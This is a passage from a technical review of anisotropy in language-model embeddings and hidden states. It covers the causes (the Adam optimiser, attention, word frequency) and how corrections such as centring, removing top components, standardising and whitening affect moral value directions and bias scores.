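Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) concluded in *Too Much in Common* that the embeddings share a large common component but don't really form a narrow cone, which would leave little room for words to differ. At each training step, every embedding except the correct token's moves along the same line, and the common component builds up over many steps. Subtracting the average embedding restored a nearly even spread. A round cloud of points far from the origin looks like a narrow cone because the points all lie in similar directions from the origin.

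For embeddings, then, anisotropy is mainly a common offset, and the differences between words survive it largely intact.

### The optimiser

The account so far doesn't explain how the average embedding could move, because the pushes on the different tokens in one step cancel exactly. Suppose the model gives "house" a probability of 0.5, "home" 0.3 and "domicile" 0.2, and the next word is "house". The three embeddings move by 0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, which add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk prove that the sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1, so simple gradient descent leaves the average where it began.

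Most language models train with a different optimiser, Adam. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients, called the second moment, and divides the parameter's updates by the square root of this average. This gives larger steps to parameters that usually have small gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the second moments of embeddings during training and found them roughly proportional to how often each token occurs. A token that is 100 times rarer therefore gets updates about 10 times larger for the same gradient.

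If "domicile" in the example is 100 times rarer than the other two words, its move grows from −0.2h to −2h. The three moves then sum to 0.5h − 0.3h − 2h = −1.8h, and the average of the three embeddings shifts by −0.6h. Such shifts accumulate over training as long as the hidden states have a direction in common. Otherwise they would largely cancel, so the explanation depends on some unevenness in the hidden states.

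Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested the explanation by changing the optimiser. Their version, Coupled Adam, gives every token the same second moment, the average over the vocabulary. These are the mean-norm ratios of the resulting embeddings:

| Models | Standard Adam | Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 125 to 760 million parameters | 0.63–0.82 | 0.01–0.03 |
| 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters | 0.40–0.45 | 0.03–0.14 |

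Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tried simple gradient descent with momentum on the smallest model, and it also left the ratio at 0.01 to 0.02. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between rarity and drift, because only the treatment of the embeddings changed and the offset almost disappeared. However, the larger models had just one run for each setting and kept a small offset under Coupled Adam. The researchers suspect that weight tying causes this remaining offset, but they didn't test this.

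The offset seems to do little for prediction. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser, and in the small models the correlation between the embeddings' cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.16 or less to at least 0.55. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) explains why the training loss doesn't remove the offset. Subtracting one vector from all the output embeddings changes every token's score by the same amount, which doesn't affect the probabilities because they depend only on differences between scores.

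They also locate the effect in the output embeddings, not the input embeddings. This agrees with Machina and Mercer's 2024 finding that the large Pythia models, which don't tie their weights, are more isotropic than similar models. With weight tying, the input embeddings have the offset too, because they are the same vectors as the output embeddings.

### Attention and hidden states

The experiments with Adam measured token embeddings, which are the same in every context. Most value directions come from hidden states or from sentence embeddings built from them. An offset in the token embeddings doesn't explain why hidden states are anisotropic many layers later. Ethayarajh found that almost all the hidden layers of BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo were more anisotropic than their input layers, which suggests that processing context adds to the anisotropy.

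Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked for the cause of anisotropy in attention, the operation that passes information between tokens in transformers such as BERT and GPT-2. The model computes a query and a key from each token's hidden state. It takes the inner product of one token's query with the key of each token it can attend to, and converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. Attention is sharp when a few tokens get nearly all the weight.

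Rare tokens are probably not the whole explanation, because models that read single characters or bytes are anisotropic too, even though their vocabularies contain few rare items. Godey and colleagues measured several such models on Wikipedia text, and all of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. The models that also predicted characters or bytes seemed even more anisotropic than the others. Three speech models had average cosine similarities of at least 0.2 in every layer. Two of the four image transformers were also clearly anisotropic, but the other two were not, and neither were most image models based on convolution, an older technique.

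Godey and colleagues then studied an untrained transformer layer with BERT's initial settings. Its outputs were slightly more similar to one another than its inputs were. Adding a large common vector to the inputs also made attention sharper. In saved copies of BERT from different stages of training, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper. They infer that training favours sharp attention and that anisotropy helps to produce it.

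One step in this argument is weak, because larger inner products between the average query and the average key can't sharpen attention on their own. For a given query, the average key adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. A component common to the queries can sharpen attention, because it raises the scores of some keys more than others. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they found correlations without proving causes, and that sharp attention might be possible without anisotropy.

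Godey and colleagues also asked whether a common offset explains the anisotropy of hidden states. They checked whether layers with a longer average vector had higher cosine similarities. They found this in most models that read words or word pieces, but not in GPT-2 or some character and speech models. The test is hard to interpret because they didn't divide the length of the average vector by the typical length of the vectors. Doubling every vector in a layer would double the length of the average without changing any cosine similarity.

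Attention can't be the only cause, since a model without it can be just as anisotropic. Mamba is an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the text, called its state. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) compared the final states of a small Mamba model for 1,000 pairs of sentences and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. The first eight coordinates of the states for "The cat sat on the mat" and a sentence about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. It is less clear how much this affects the vectors Mamba passes on from its state. For averages of those vectors, Wagh and Singh report a cosine similarity of 0.9966 on one set of sentences and 0.453 on another.

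*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) proposes that anisotropy also arises because models can represent syntax in a few directions and training updates tend to align with them. This would help explain concentrated variance, which the offset accounts leave unexplained. Syntax can't explain the anisotropy of image models, though, so it is at most a contributing cause.

### How large the effect is in recent models

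Ethayarajh (2019) found that the average cosine similarity between random words in GPT-2 was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12, the last layer. BERT and ELMo also tended to be more anisotropic in their higher layers, although BERT's last layer was much less anisotropic than the one before it.

Diera and colleagues applied both formulas to every layer of three models for computer code. The table gives the lowest and highest values across layers, and the last column gives the squared ratio, as a check on the relation between the two measures.

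| Model | Average cosine similarity | Mean-norm ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 |

The squared ratios are close to the cosine similarities, so both formulas are evidently measuring the same offset. StarEncoder is a small model that reads text in both directions, like BERT. The other two are larger and generate text from left to right. CodeLlama is least anisotropic around its middle layers, but even there the average similarity between pairs of random programs is 0.74.

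These figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2, because Ethayarajh compared single words, whereas Diera and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a program. Averaging keeps the common offset and cancels much of the variation between tokens. If random tokens have an average cosine similarity of 0.5 and vary independently, averages of 20 tokens will have a similarity of 1 / (1 + 1/20), or about 0.95. Sentence embeddings made by averaging tokens tend to have high similarities for the same reason. Wagh and Singh found 0.984 with averaged tokens for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, though they used pairs of sentences from a similarity test instead of random pairs. The programs Diera and colleagues used were also all solutions to competition problems, so they may have more in common than random texts would.

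Anisotropy also varies by layer in general language models. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, measured the average similarity between randomly chosen words in BERT and in Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a cut-down version of Meta's Llama 2. In BERT, similarity rose steadily from the early layers to the late ones. In Llama, it jumped at the second layer, fell back, stayed fairly level through the middle layers and rose again towards the end. A value direction from the middle of such a model and one from its last layer therefore come from spaces that differ in anisotropy.

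Further training can raise or lower anisotropy. Feng and colleagues also tested versions of Sheared-Llama that had learned to use context on both sides of a word, and these were more anisotropic than the base model in every layer. Some versions then had contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. This reduced anisotropy when the matches were two slightly altered encodings of the same sentence, but increased it when they came from labelled data. The anisotropy of a base model is therefore a poor predictor of the anisotropy of a sentence encoder made from it, such as the Sentence-BERT model behind MoralDirection.

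The anisotropy of token embeddings also differs greatly between recent models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six large models and found that those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

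## What anisotropy does to a value direction, and what the corrections change

A shared offset badly distorts some value scores and has no effect on others. Two texts with exactly opposite moral content might have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first coordinate is the mean they share and the second is their moral content. Their inner product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has length √10, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. Centring subtracts the mean vector, which moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1) and changes their cosine similarity to −1.

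These proportions are realistic for some layers. Adler and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each type of token and measured how far these averages lie from their common mean. In GPT-2's last layer, the average distance is 0.3 times the length of the common mean. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, it is 0.6 to 0.7 times that length. At that ratio, two opposite texts would have a cosine similarity of about 0.4.

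### Which scores depend on the offset

The Moral Choice Machine subtracts a question's cosine similarity with "no" from its cosine similarity with "yes". If "yes" lies at (3, 1) and "no" at (3, −1), a question at (3, 1) scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Centring removes the shared offset of (3, 0), and the question then scores 1 − (−1) = 2. The sign is right both times, but the offset makes the score ten times smaller, so accidental differences between the two answers matter more.

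Cosine similarity can put texts in the wrong order if the mean vector has a component along the value direction. Suppose this component adds 3 to every projection, while a good text adds 1 and a bad text subtracts 1, so their projections are 4 and 2. If the good text also has an unrelated component of length 3 at right angles to the value direction, and the bad text has one of length 1, their total lengths are 5 and 2.24. Their cosine similarities with the value direction are then 0.80 for the good text and 0.89 for the bad one. Centring restores the correct order by changing these similarities to 0.32 and −0.71.

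Something similar happens in a real model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) took the inner products of a model's output embeddings with one fixed vector, then rescaled the embeddings to length one and repeated the calculation. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated with centring but nearly uncorrelated without it.

The mean vector also affects PCA without centring, because the first component is the direction with the largest sum of squares measured from the origin. For (3, 1) and (3, −1), that sum is 18 along the mean vector and 2 along the content direction. The first component therefore points along the mean vector and accounts for 90% of the total, and both texts score 3 on it.

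A difference in means cancels the offset, since (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2). Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* about the directions they add to a model's hidden states. They found an average cosine similarity of 0.75 between random text tokens in one model, but centring could not change the added directions, because each was a difference between two averages. Paired differences also cancel the offset. But if a researcher always subtracts the bad text from the good one, the average difference is the moral difference itself, and centring the differences before PCA would remove it, so the order of subtraction has to vary from pair to pair.

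Subtraction can also introduce a common component. Suppose a researcher finds directions for several concepts by subtracting the same neutral average from each concept's average. If all the averages, including the neutral one, are equally long and at right angles to one another, any two of the directions will have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because the same neutral average was subtracted from both. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports a similar figure for six unrelated concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment, although it used linear probes instead of averages. The mean cosine similarity was 0.53 when all six probes shared one set of neutral sentences, and 0.013 when each concept had its own matched set. A cosine similarity of 0.5 between a moral direction and a pleasantness direction could therefore come entirely from using the same neutral sentences for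 both.

### Why a cut-off can fail when the ranking survives

For a text with mean vector m and content x, the projection onto a direction u is

(m + x) · u = m · u + x · u

The first term is the same for every text of one kind, so it can't change their order. It may differ between kinds of text, and it changes which texts score above a fixed cut-off. Suppose a researcher sets a cut-off of 0 using short questions, where good acts score about 1 and bad acts about −1. If the mean vector of news reports adds 2.5, reports of good acts score about 3.5 and reports of bad acts about 1.5. Every report then scores above the cut-off, though the reports are still ranked correctly among themselves. A ranking that combines reports and questions is wrong, because a report of a bad act scores higher than a question about a good one.

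The gap between two kinds of material can be much larger than the difference being measured. Zeng and colleagues studied UniAR, a model that generates both text and images, and averaged its hidden states for happy and sad examples of each. In the middle layers, the average happy image was 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. Two random directions in this model typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.016. If the text–image gap aligned with the happy–sad direction by only that much, it would shift the scores by 53 × 0.016, or about 0.85 of the distance between happy and sad images. A cut-off set on sentences would then be nearly useless for images, even though the happy–sad directions for text and images were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.47.

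One remedy is to subtract a separate mean for each kind of text. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) does this for each language in a translation model and compares the results with those from a single global mean. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracked average representations over time and tried several corrections. Subtracting one overall mean lowered the similarity between neighbouring points in time from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39. Centring within each month, or removing a linear trend, lowered it to between 0.26 and 0.32.

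But subtracting each group's own mean can remove real moral differences. Crime reports describe worse conduct on average than letters of thanks, yet after the subtraction both groups would have the same average score on the value direction. Separate means may also be unnecessary for some sentence encoders. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) found that each encoder's mean vector was nearly the same across languages and prompts.

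### Outlier dimensions

A difference in means cancels any offset common to all the texts, but a coordinate that varies enormously from text to text can still distort it. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a few such coordinates can dominate cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term per coordinate. They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens to find its share of the total. In layer 11 of XLNet, an older language model, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity. One coordinate accounted for 88% in layer 11 of BERT, and three accounted for 97% in the last layer of GPT-2.

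The same few coordinates largely determine which tokens have similar vectors. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new cosine similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. This mismatch between the coordinates' effects on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. The coordinates often responded to full stops and to the first position in a text. If more of the good texts than the bad ones end in a full stop, a value direction taken from the last token could partly measure punctuation.

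Chance differences alone can distort an estimated value direction. Suppose a researcher has 50 good and 50 bad texts, whose averages differ by 2 along the coordinate that encodes value. Another coordinate is unrelated to value but has a standard deviation of 100. The two groups' averages on that coordinate will typically differ by about 100 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 20. Ignoring all other coordinates, the difference in means then has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the true value direction. Scores from projecting texts onto a direction are also affected, because a weight of just 0.05 on the outlier coordinate moves a typical text's score by 5. Centring fixes neither problem, since it subtracts the same vector from every text's representation.

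### What centring can and cannot repair

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, tested the effect of centring on Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They sorted hidden states into clusters and found that the average cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 afterwards.

The fall to 0.002 shows that the offset was large and that centring removed it. It is little evidence that the remaining similarities are meaningful, because the positive and negative inner products of vectors that average to zero must nearly cancel. Checking whether the similarities are meaningful requires comparing them with an outside standard.

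In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) took American survey data as such a standard. Robbani measured the cosine distances between 169 demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, in Mistral-7B's hidden states, and correlated these distances with the differences between the groups' survey answers. The groups were of several types, each defined by a pair of attributes such as race and religion.

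| Comparison | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| All groups together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Centring improved the overall correlation but lowered it within each of the three types tested. Robbani attributes the overall gain to better-aligned scales across types and does not use centring in the main analysis. The same could happen to a value direction tested on a mixture of verbs, news reports and dialogues, so an improvement on the mixture should also be checked within each kind of text.

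It is less clear why centring would make comparisons within a type worse. Cosine similarity may lose information about degree once the offset is removed. Suppose a fib lies at (3, −0.5) and a murder at (3, −2), with the mean at (3, 0). Their cosine similarities with the value direction (0, 1) are −0.16 and −0.55 before centring, but both are −1 afterwards. The loss is less complete for real texts because they have other content. Projecting the centred vectors onto the value direction avoids the problem, since the scores are still −0.5 and −2.

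The zero point also depends on the sample used to compute the mean. If the sample contains only good acts, centring gives them an average score of 0, so some good acts will get negative scores. A sample with nine good acts for every bad one would also move the zero point towards the good end.

### Removing the top components

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, went a step further than centring. They had found that the mean of the word vectors in several older models was between a sixth and a half as long as the average vector. Even after they subtracted it, most of the remaining variation lay in a few directions. Their correction has three steps:

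1. Subtract the mean vector of the whole vocabulary.
2. Use PCA to find the directions along which the centred vectors vary most.
3. Subtract each vector's projections onto the first D of these directions, where D is about a hundredth of the number of coordinates.

The correction removes about three components from vectors with 300 coordinates, and would remove seven or eight from BERT's 768. It improved the match with human ratings of word similarity on most of Mu and Viswanath's tests. It helped less with analogies, which they attribute to that task already subtracting one word vector from another, which cancels part of the dominant components. A difference in means should benefit less for the same reason. The top components also largely reflect word frequency, so removing them may reduce that confound.

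Value may itself be a top component, in which case removing the top components removes it too. If good and bad acts lie at 1 and −1 along the first component, removing that component gives both a score of 0. This would happen to MoralDirection if Schramowski and colleagues removed the first component of their 64 verbs, since that component is their moral direction. Taking the components from a large general vocabulary reduces the risk but may not eliminate it, since two of the three random sets of common verbs also produced a first component that partly tracked people's moral answers.

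*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) provides evidence that the effect of removing top components depends on the encoder. The study compared cosine similarities with human labels for pairs of sentences, using nineteen encoders and seven datasets. In nine encoders, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. Removing the top ten components from these raised their average correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417, whereas removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten encoders, whose variance was spread more evenly, the same correction lowered the correlation by 0.014, evidently because the top components carried useful information. Most encoders trained to compare sentences were in the second group, so removing components from a value direction built on such an encoder is more likely to do harm.

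A milder correction removes only the direction of the mean. This deletes all variation along that direction, whereas centring subtracts just the average. If the mean vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the value direction, 80% of the value direction's length remains. Ren and colleagues argue that this method is less sensitive than subtraction to errors in the estimated mean. It clearly improved classification performance for 29 of 38 sentence encoders and clearly worsened it for none. However, the researchers had deliberately added encoders with long mean vectors, and these benefited most.

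### Standardising and rank-based measures

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every coordinate varies equally. In the earlier example, it reduces the chance difference on the outlier coordinate from 20 to about 0.2, well below the difference in value. Standardising worked best of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel tested against human ratings of word similarity. It improved the match in nearly all layers, apart from the early layers of BERT. Centring alone didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates varied too much. Removing the top seven components usually helped, but results were still poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

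Brzozowski and Chung object that the coordinate axes of hidden states are arbitrary, so there is no geometric reason to rescale each one separately. The outlier dimensions weaken this objection, because if the axes were arbitrary, a single one would be very unlikely to account for over 99% of the similarity. The objection is stronger for the ordinary coordinates, because standardising enlarges those that hardly vary and may contain only noise.

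Standardising can also fail to remove a dominant direction that is spread over many coordinates. If 300 coordinates always rise and fall together, each can have a variance of 1 while their shared direction has a variance of 300. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation then changes nothing, because each standard deviation is already 1.

Another option is to keep the vectors and change the similarity measure. A rank-based measure replaces each number in a vector with its rank among the vector's coordinates, then correlates the ranks. One coordinate in XLNet's last layer averages 180, while the others average close to 0. Ranking preserves only the fact that this coordinate is the largest of 768. Parupudi compared nineteen measures that need no fitting and found that none beat cosine similarity by a useful margin on the ten evenly spread encoders. On the other nine, the rank-based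 measure raised the average correlation with human labels by 0.053.

The share of variance in the largest coordinate predicted how much the best alternative would gain, with a correlation of 0.95 across the nineteen encoders. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and a gain of 0.148. An encoder's training was a less reliable predictor. E5-Mistral was trained for cosine comparisons but still had concentrated variance and benefited from other measures, while multilingual BERT had no such training and did not benefit. Rank-based measures discard the sizes of the coordinates, however, so they may blur differences of degree in value scores.

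### Whitening

Whitening equalises the variance in every direction, including directions that run diagonally across the coordinates. It subtracts the mean μ and multiplies the result by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Whitening here means finding the principal components, dividing the scores on each by their standard deviation, and rotating the result back to the original axes. A component with a variance of 100 shrinks by a factor of 10, and one with a variance of 0.01 grows by a factor of 10.

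Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tested whitening on a common measure of bias in word vectors. The measure takes a word's average cosine similarity with pleasant words, subtracts its average similarity with unpleasant words, and compares the results for two groups of words. One would expect musical instruments to score higher than weapons, giving a positive effect. In GPT-2, the effect was −0.87 before whitening and 1.05 afterwards. A score based on cosine similarity can thus have the wrong sign in a highly anisotropic space. But whitening includes centring, so this comparison doesn't show whether centring alone would have corrected the sign.

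Across seven models and ten tests, whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of 70 cases, with twelve associations losing significance and ten gaining it. Eight of the twelve losses were in tests that compared European-American and African-American names. Those tests have no obvious correct answer, unlike the test that compares instruments and weapons, so the change alone doesn't show which result to trust. Whitening seems to have removed a real association in one encoder, a version of RoBERTa trained to compare sentences, where the instruments-and-weapons effect fell from 1.47 to 0.15.

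Ren and colleagues compared milder and stronger corrections on five sentence encoders. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the average score over several hundred tasks. All the encoders produce vectors of length one, so the length of the mean vector equals the mean-norm ratio.

| Encoder | Length of mean vector | Remove direction of mean | Centre and remove top component | Whiten |
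|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base | 0.59 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| Nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Whitening lowered the scores of all five, including the most anisotropic one. In GPT-2, however, Ono and colleagues found that whitening raised the correlation with one set of human similarity ratings from 0.263 to 0.620. Whitening had much more to correct there, because GPT-2 had an average cosine similarity of 0.997 and had never been trained to compare texts. In the same study, whitening slightly worsened the results of the two trained sentence encoders on a test of sentence similarity.

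Whitening a list of good and bad acts before running PCA makes the variance equal in all directions, which leaves no first component to use as the value direction. Whitening with a separate reference sample avoids this, but the sample must be large. A covariance matrix for 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct entries, and 64 verbs are too few to estimate them because they vary along at most 63 directions. Ono and colleagues used up to 100,000 sentences or words and still added a small constant to the variances to keep the weakest components from growing too much.

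Whitening suits a difference in means better. If d is the original difference, a text's score on the whitened direction is d′Σ⁻¹x, apart from a constant and a change of scale. This is the linear discriminant, a standard classifier that gives less weight to directions with a lot of irrelevant variation, so it would largely ignore the outlier coordinate in the earlier example. But it would not separate rightness from pleasantness if the two always went together in the texts.

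### When uneven geometry is useful

Some of the anisotropy may arise because the texts fall into groups. For example, two separate clusters of good and bad acts are enough to make a space anisotropic. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues more generally that a space cannot be both isotropic and clustered, and supports this with tests on real data. Forcing the space to be isotropic can therefore make classification harder. The paper also notes that isotropy has been useful for tasks such as sentence similarity, without a full explanation of why.

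This distinction matters for a value direction, which separates good texts from bad ones and so works more like a classifier than a similarity measure. Most tests of the corrections use similarity ratings for pairs of words or sentences. A correction that improves results on those tests could still weaken the separation between right and wrong acts.

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* suggests another benefit: concentrating variance in a few directions reduces the number of dimensions the model effectively uses and may help it generalise. Neither argument is evidence that moral value is part of the useful structure. The dominant directions could equally well reflect grammar, topic or punctuation.

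## How word frequency enters the vectors and can pass for value

The dominant directions in a vector space can also reflect how common words are. A frequency axis can be mistaken for a value direction only if the vectors encode frequency and good words tend to be more common than bad ones. Experiments strongly support the first condition. The second holds only weakly across the whole vocabulary, though it can hold strongly in a short, hand-picked word list.

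### Frequency in static word vectors

Much of the evidence comes from static word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Methods such as word2vec, GloVe and FastText learn these vectors from which words occur near each other in a body of text.

*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that a vector's length correlates with the word's frequency, that a classifier can tell common words from rare ones by their vectors, and that the leading principal components seem to follow frequency. Extra length makes a word's projection onto a value direction more extreme without changing its sign, whereas a component that runs from rare to common words can change the order in which that direction ranks them. Frequency also affects the token embeddings of language models, because training pushes rare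 tokens away from the hidden states.

Valentini and colleagues trained all three methods on the English Wikipedia, grouped the words by frequency and averaged the cosine similarities of 500 random pairs for each combination of groups. Pairs of common words had the highest average similarity with every method. With GloVe, words of similar frequency also tended to have similar vectors, while words that occurred a million times had little similarity to words that occurred a hundred times.

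### What happens when the text is shuffled

This pattern might arise because common words really do have more similar meanings. To test this, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words in Wikipedia and retrained the embeddings. Shuffling kept each word's frequency the same but made its neighbours random. If frequency didn't affect the embeddings, any two words would then be equally similar on average.

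In the shuffled text, common words were still highly similar to one another. Similarity fell for other pairs of words, in ways that differed between methods. The first two principal components followed frequency in the original text, and even more closely in the shuffled text. Four more shuffles and a similarity measure based on straight-line distance gave the same qualitative result. The dependence on frequency also appeared in all 78 combinations of training settings that the researchers tried.

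Shuffling is a strong control because it removes every explanation based on meaning, including those a researcher could miss when adjusting for grammar, topic and number of senses. Only the word counts and chance remain in shuffled text, so a pattern that reappears in every shuffle must come from the counts and the training method.

However, the control doesn't measure how much of a score in ordinary text comes from frequency, because the vectors there also reflect real contexts. It also requires training from scratch. Training word2vec and FastText on one pass through Wikipedia took about an hour on a desktop computer, but the same experiment with a large language model would be very expensive.

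Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, applied the control to a score with the same form as some value scores:

score(x) = average cos(x, words in list A) − average cos(x, words in list B)

List A contained female words such as "she" and "daughter", and list B contained male words such as "he" and "son". Replacing them with pleasant and unpleasant words would give a simple pleasantness score. Shuffling Wikipedia removed any real association between words and gender, yet in five shuffled copies common words still scored as male on average, with large effects for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words scored as female. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times, and the researchers propose that the score reflects this difference. They expect the same problem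 with any pair of lists that differ in frequency.

A score based directly on counts largely avoided the problem. The score is the logarithm of P(x | A) / P(x | B), which compares how likely x is to occur near the words in each list. In shuffled text, x is equally likely to occur near either list, so the ratio should be about 1 whether x is common or rare. The scores leaned slightly male, but by a similar amount at all frequencies. However, this measure only detects words that occur near each other, so it misses synonyms.

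### Changing how often one word occurs

In another experiment, Valentini and colleagues kept the real contexts and changed the frequency of a single word. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until about 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences were left, while "she" stayed at over 3 million. They then retrained the embeddings and scored 4,384 words by their similarity to "she" minus their similarity to "he".

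Deleting sentences at random shouldn't change the kinds of contexts "he" appears in, but it changed the gender scores substantially. With FastText, all the words scored as female once "he" was rare enough. With GloVe, common words moved towards the female end and rare words towards the male end. "War" and "battle" could then score as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". With word2vec, the change mainly affected common words. Replacing the pronouns with "african" and "european" or with "rich" and "poor" had similar effects.

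A short calculation accounts for the GloVe pattern. Suppose one coordinate of each vector, f, is positive for common words and negative for rare ones. The inner product of x with "she" minus its inner product with "he" then includes the term

f(x) × (f(she) − f(he))

When "he" is more common than "she", the bracket is negative, so common words look male and rare words look female. Both effects reverse when "he" becomes rarer than "she". A value score contains the same term, but with the average frequencies of the good and bad words in the bracket. If the good words on a list are more common than the bad words, this term raises the score of every common word and lowers the score of every rare word, whatever the words mean.

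### Whether positive words are more common

In 1969, Boucher and Osgood drew on small cross-cultural studies to propose the Pollyanna hypothesis, that human communication has a universal bias towards the positive. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Clark and colleagues tested the idea on 24 collections of text in ten languages. Native speakers rated about 10,000 common words per language from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest). In every collection, the median rating of the 5,000 most common words was above the neutral score of 5.

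This result alone doesn't mean that a frequency axis can separate positive words from negative ones. If 60% of words are positive at every level of frequency, a word's frequency doesn't help predict whether it is positive. Dodds and colleagues found something close to this, with average happiness typically falling by only about 0.1 points over 10,000 places in the frequency ranking.

Other studies found a stronger link. *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer, 2011) concluded that people use positive words more often in English, German and Spanish. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) found a correlation of 0.18 between a word's pleasantness and the logarithm of its frequency. Average pleasantness rose by about two points on a nine-point scale from the rarest words to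 the most common. Warriner and colleagues suggest that *Positivity of the English Language*, which found similar positivity across frequency ranks, may have missed the trend because it covered only the 5,000 most common words in each collection of texts.

The correlation varies between studies. It was 0.18 for the Polish words in *Affective norms for 1,586 polish words (ANPW)* and 0.06 for the 2,902 Polish words in the *Nencki Affective Word List (NAWL)*. For 24,000 Dutch words, *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise* reports 0.01.

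The choice of scale also matters. Garcia and colleagues objected that Dodds and colleagues should have compared happiness with the logarithm of word frequency instead of with frequency rank. *Reply to Garcia et al* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2015) tested both scales on English words from Google Books. The correlation was 0.105 with log frequency and −0.042 with rank. Rarer words have higher rank numbers, so both figures mean that common words are slightly happier. Dodds and colleagues reject the first figure because its word list, which included "lolz" and "bieber", came from several sources and covered rare words unevenly. For value directions, the logarithm still seems more relevant, because the embedding experiments found differences between words whose frequencies differ by factors of ten.

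Even a correlation of r = 0.18 makes frequency a weak guide to pleasantness. If frequency and pleasantness are jointly normal, the more common of two random words is the more pleasant one with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is about 56% here, compared with 50% for guessing. Frequency alone therefore can't explain a direction that sorts a large random sample of words accurately, but it might explain accurate sorting of a short list where most of the good words happen to be common. These studies used ratings of pleasantness, and the link between frequency and moral value could be weaker or stronger.

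### When rarity looks unpleasant

Names are useful for testing whether frequency affects pleasantness scores because they have little meaning of their own. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) ran such a test by training word2vec on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they measured how much more strongly the vectors linked pleasant words to European-American names than to African-American names.

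The scores correlated at 0.23 with the results of a psychological test of implicit racial bias in the same areas. They also correlated with four other measures related to racial attitudes, although three of these correlations ran in the unexpected direction. After the researchers adjusted for the share of African-American names among all the names they counted, the first correlation fell to 0.06, and none of the five remained statistically significant.

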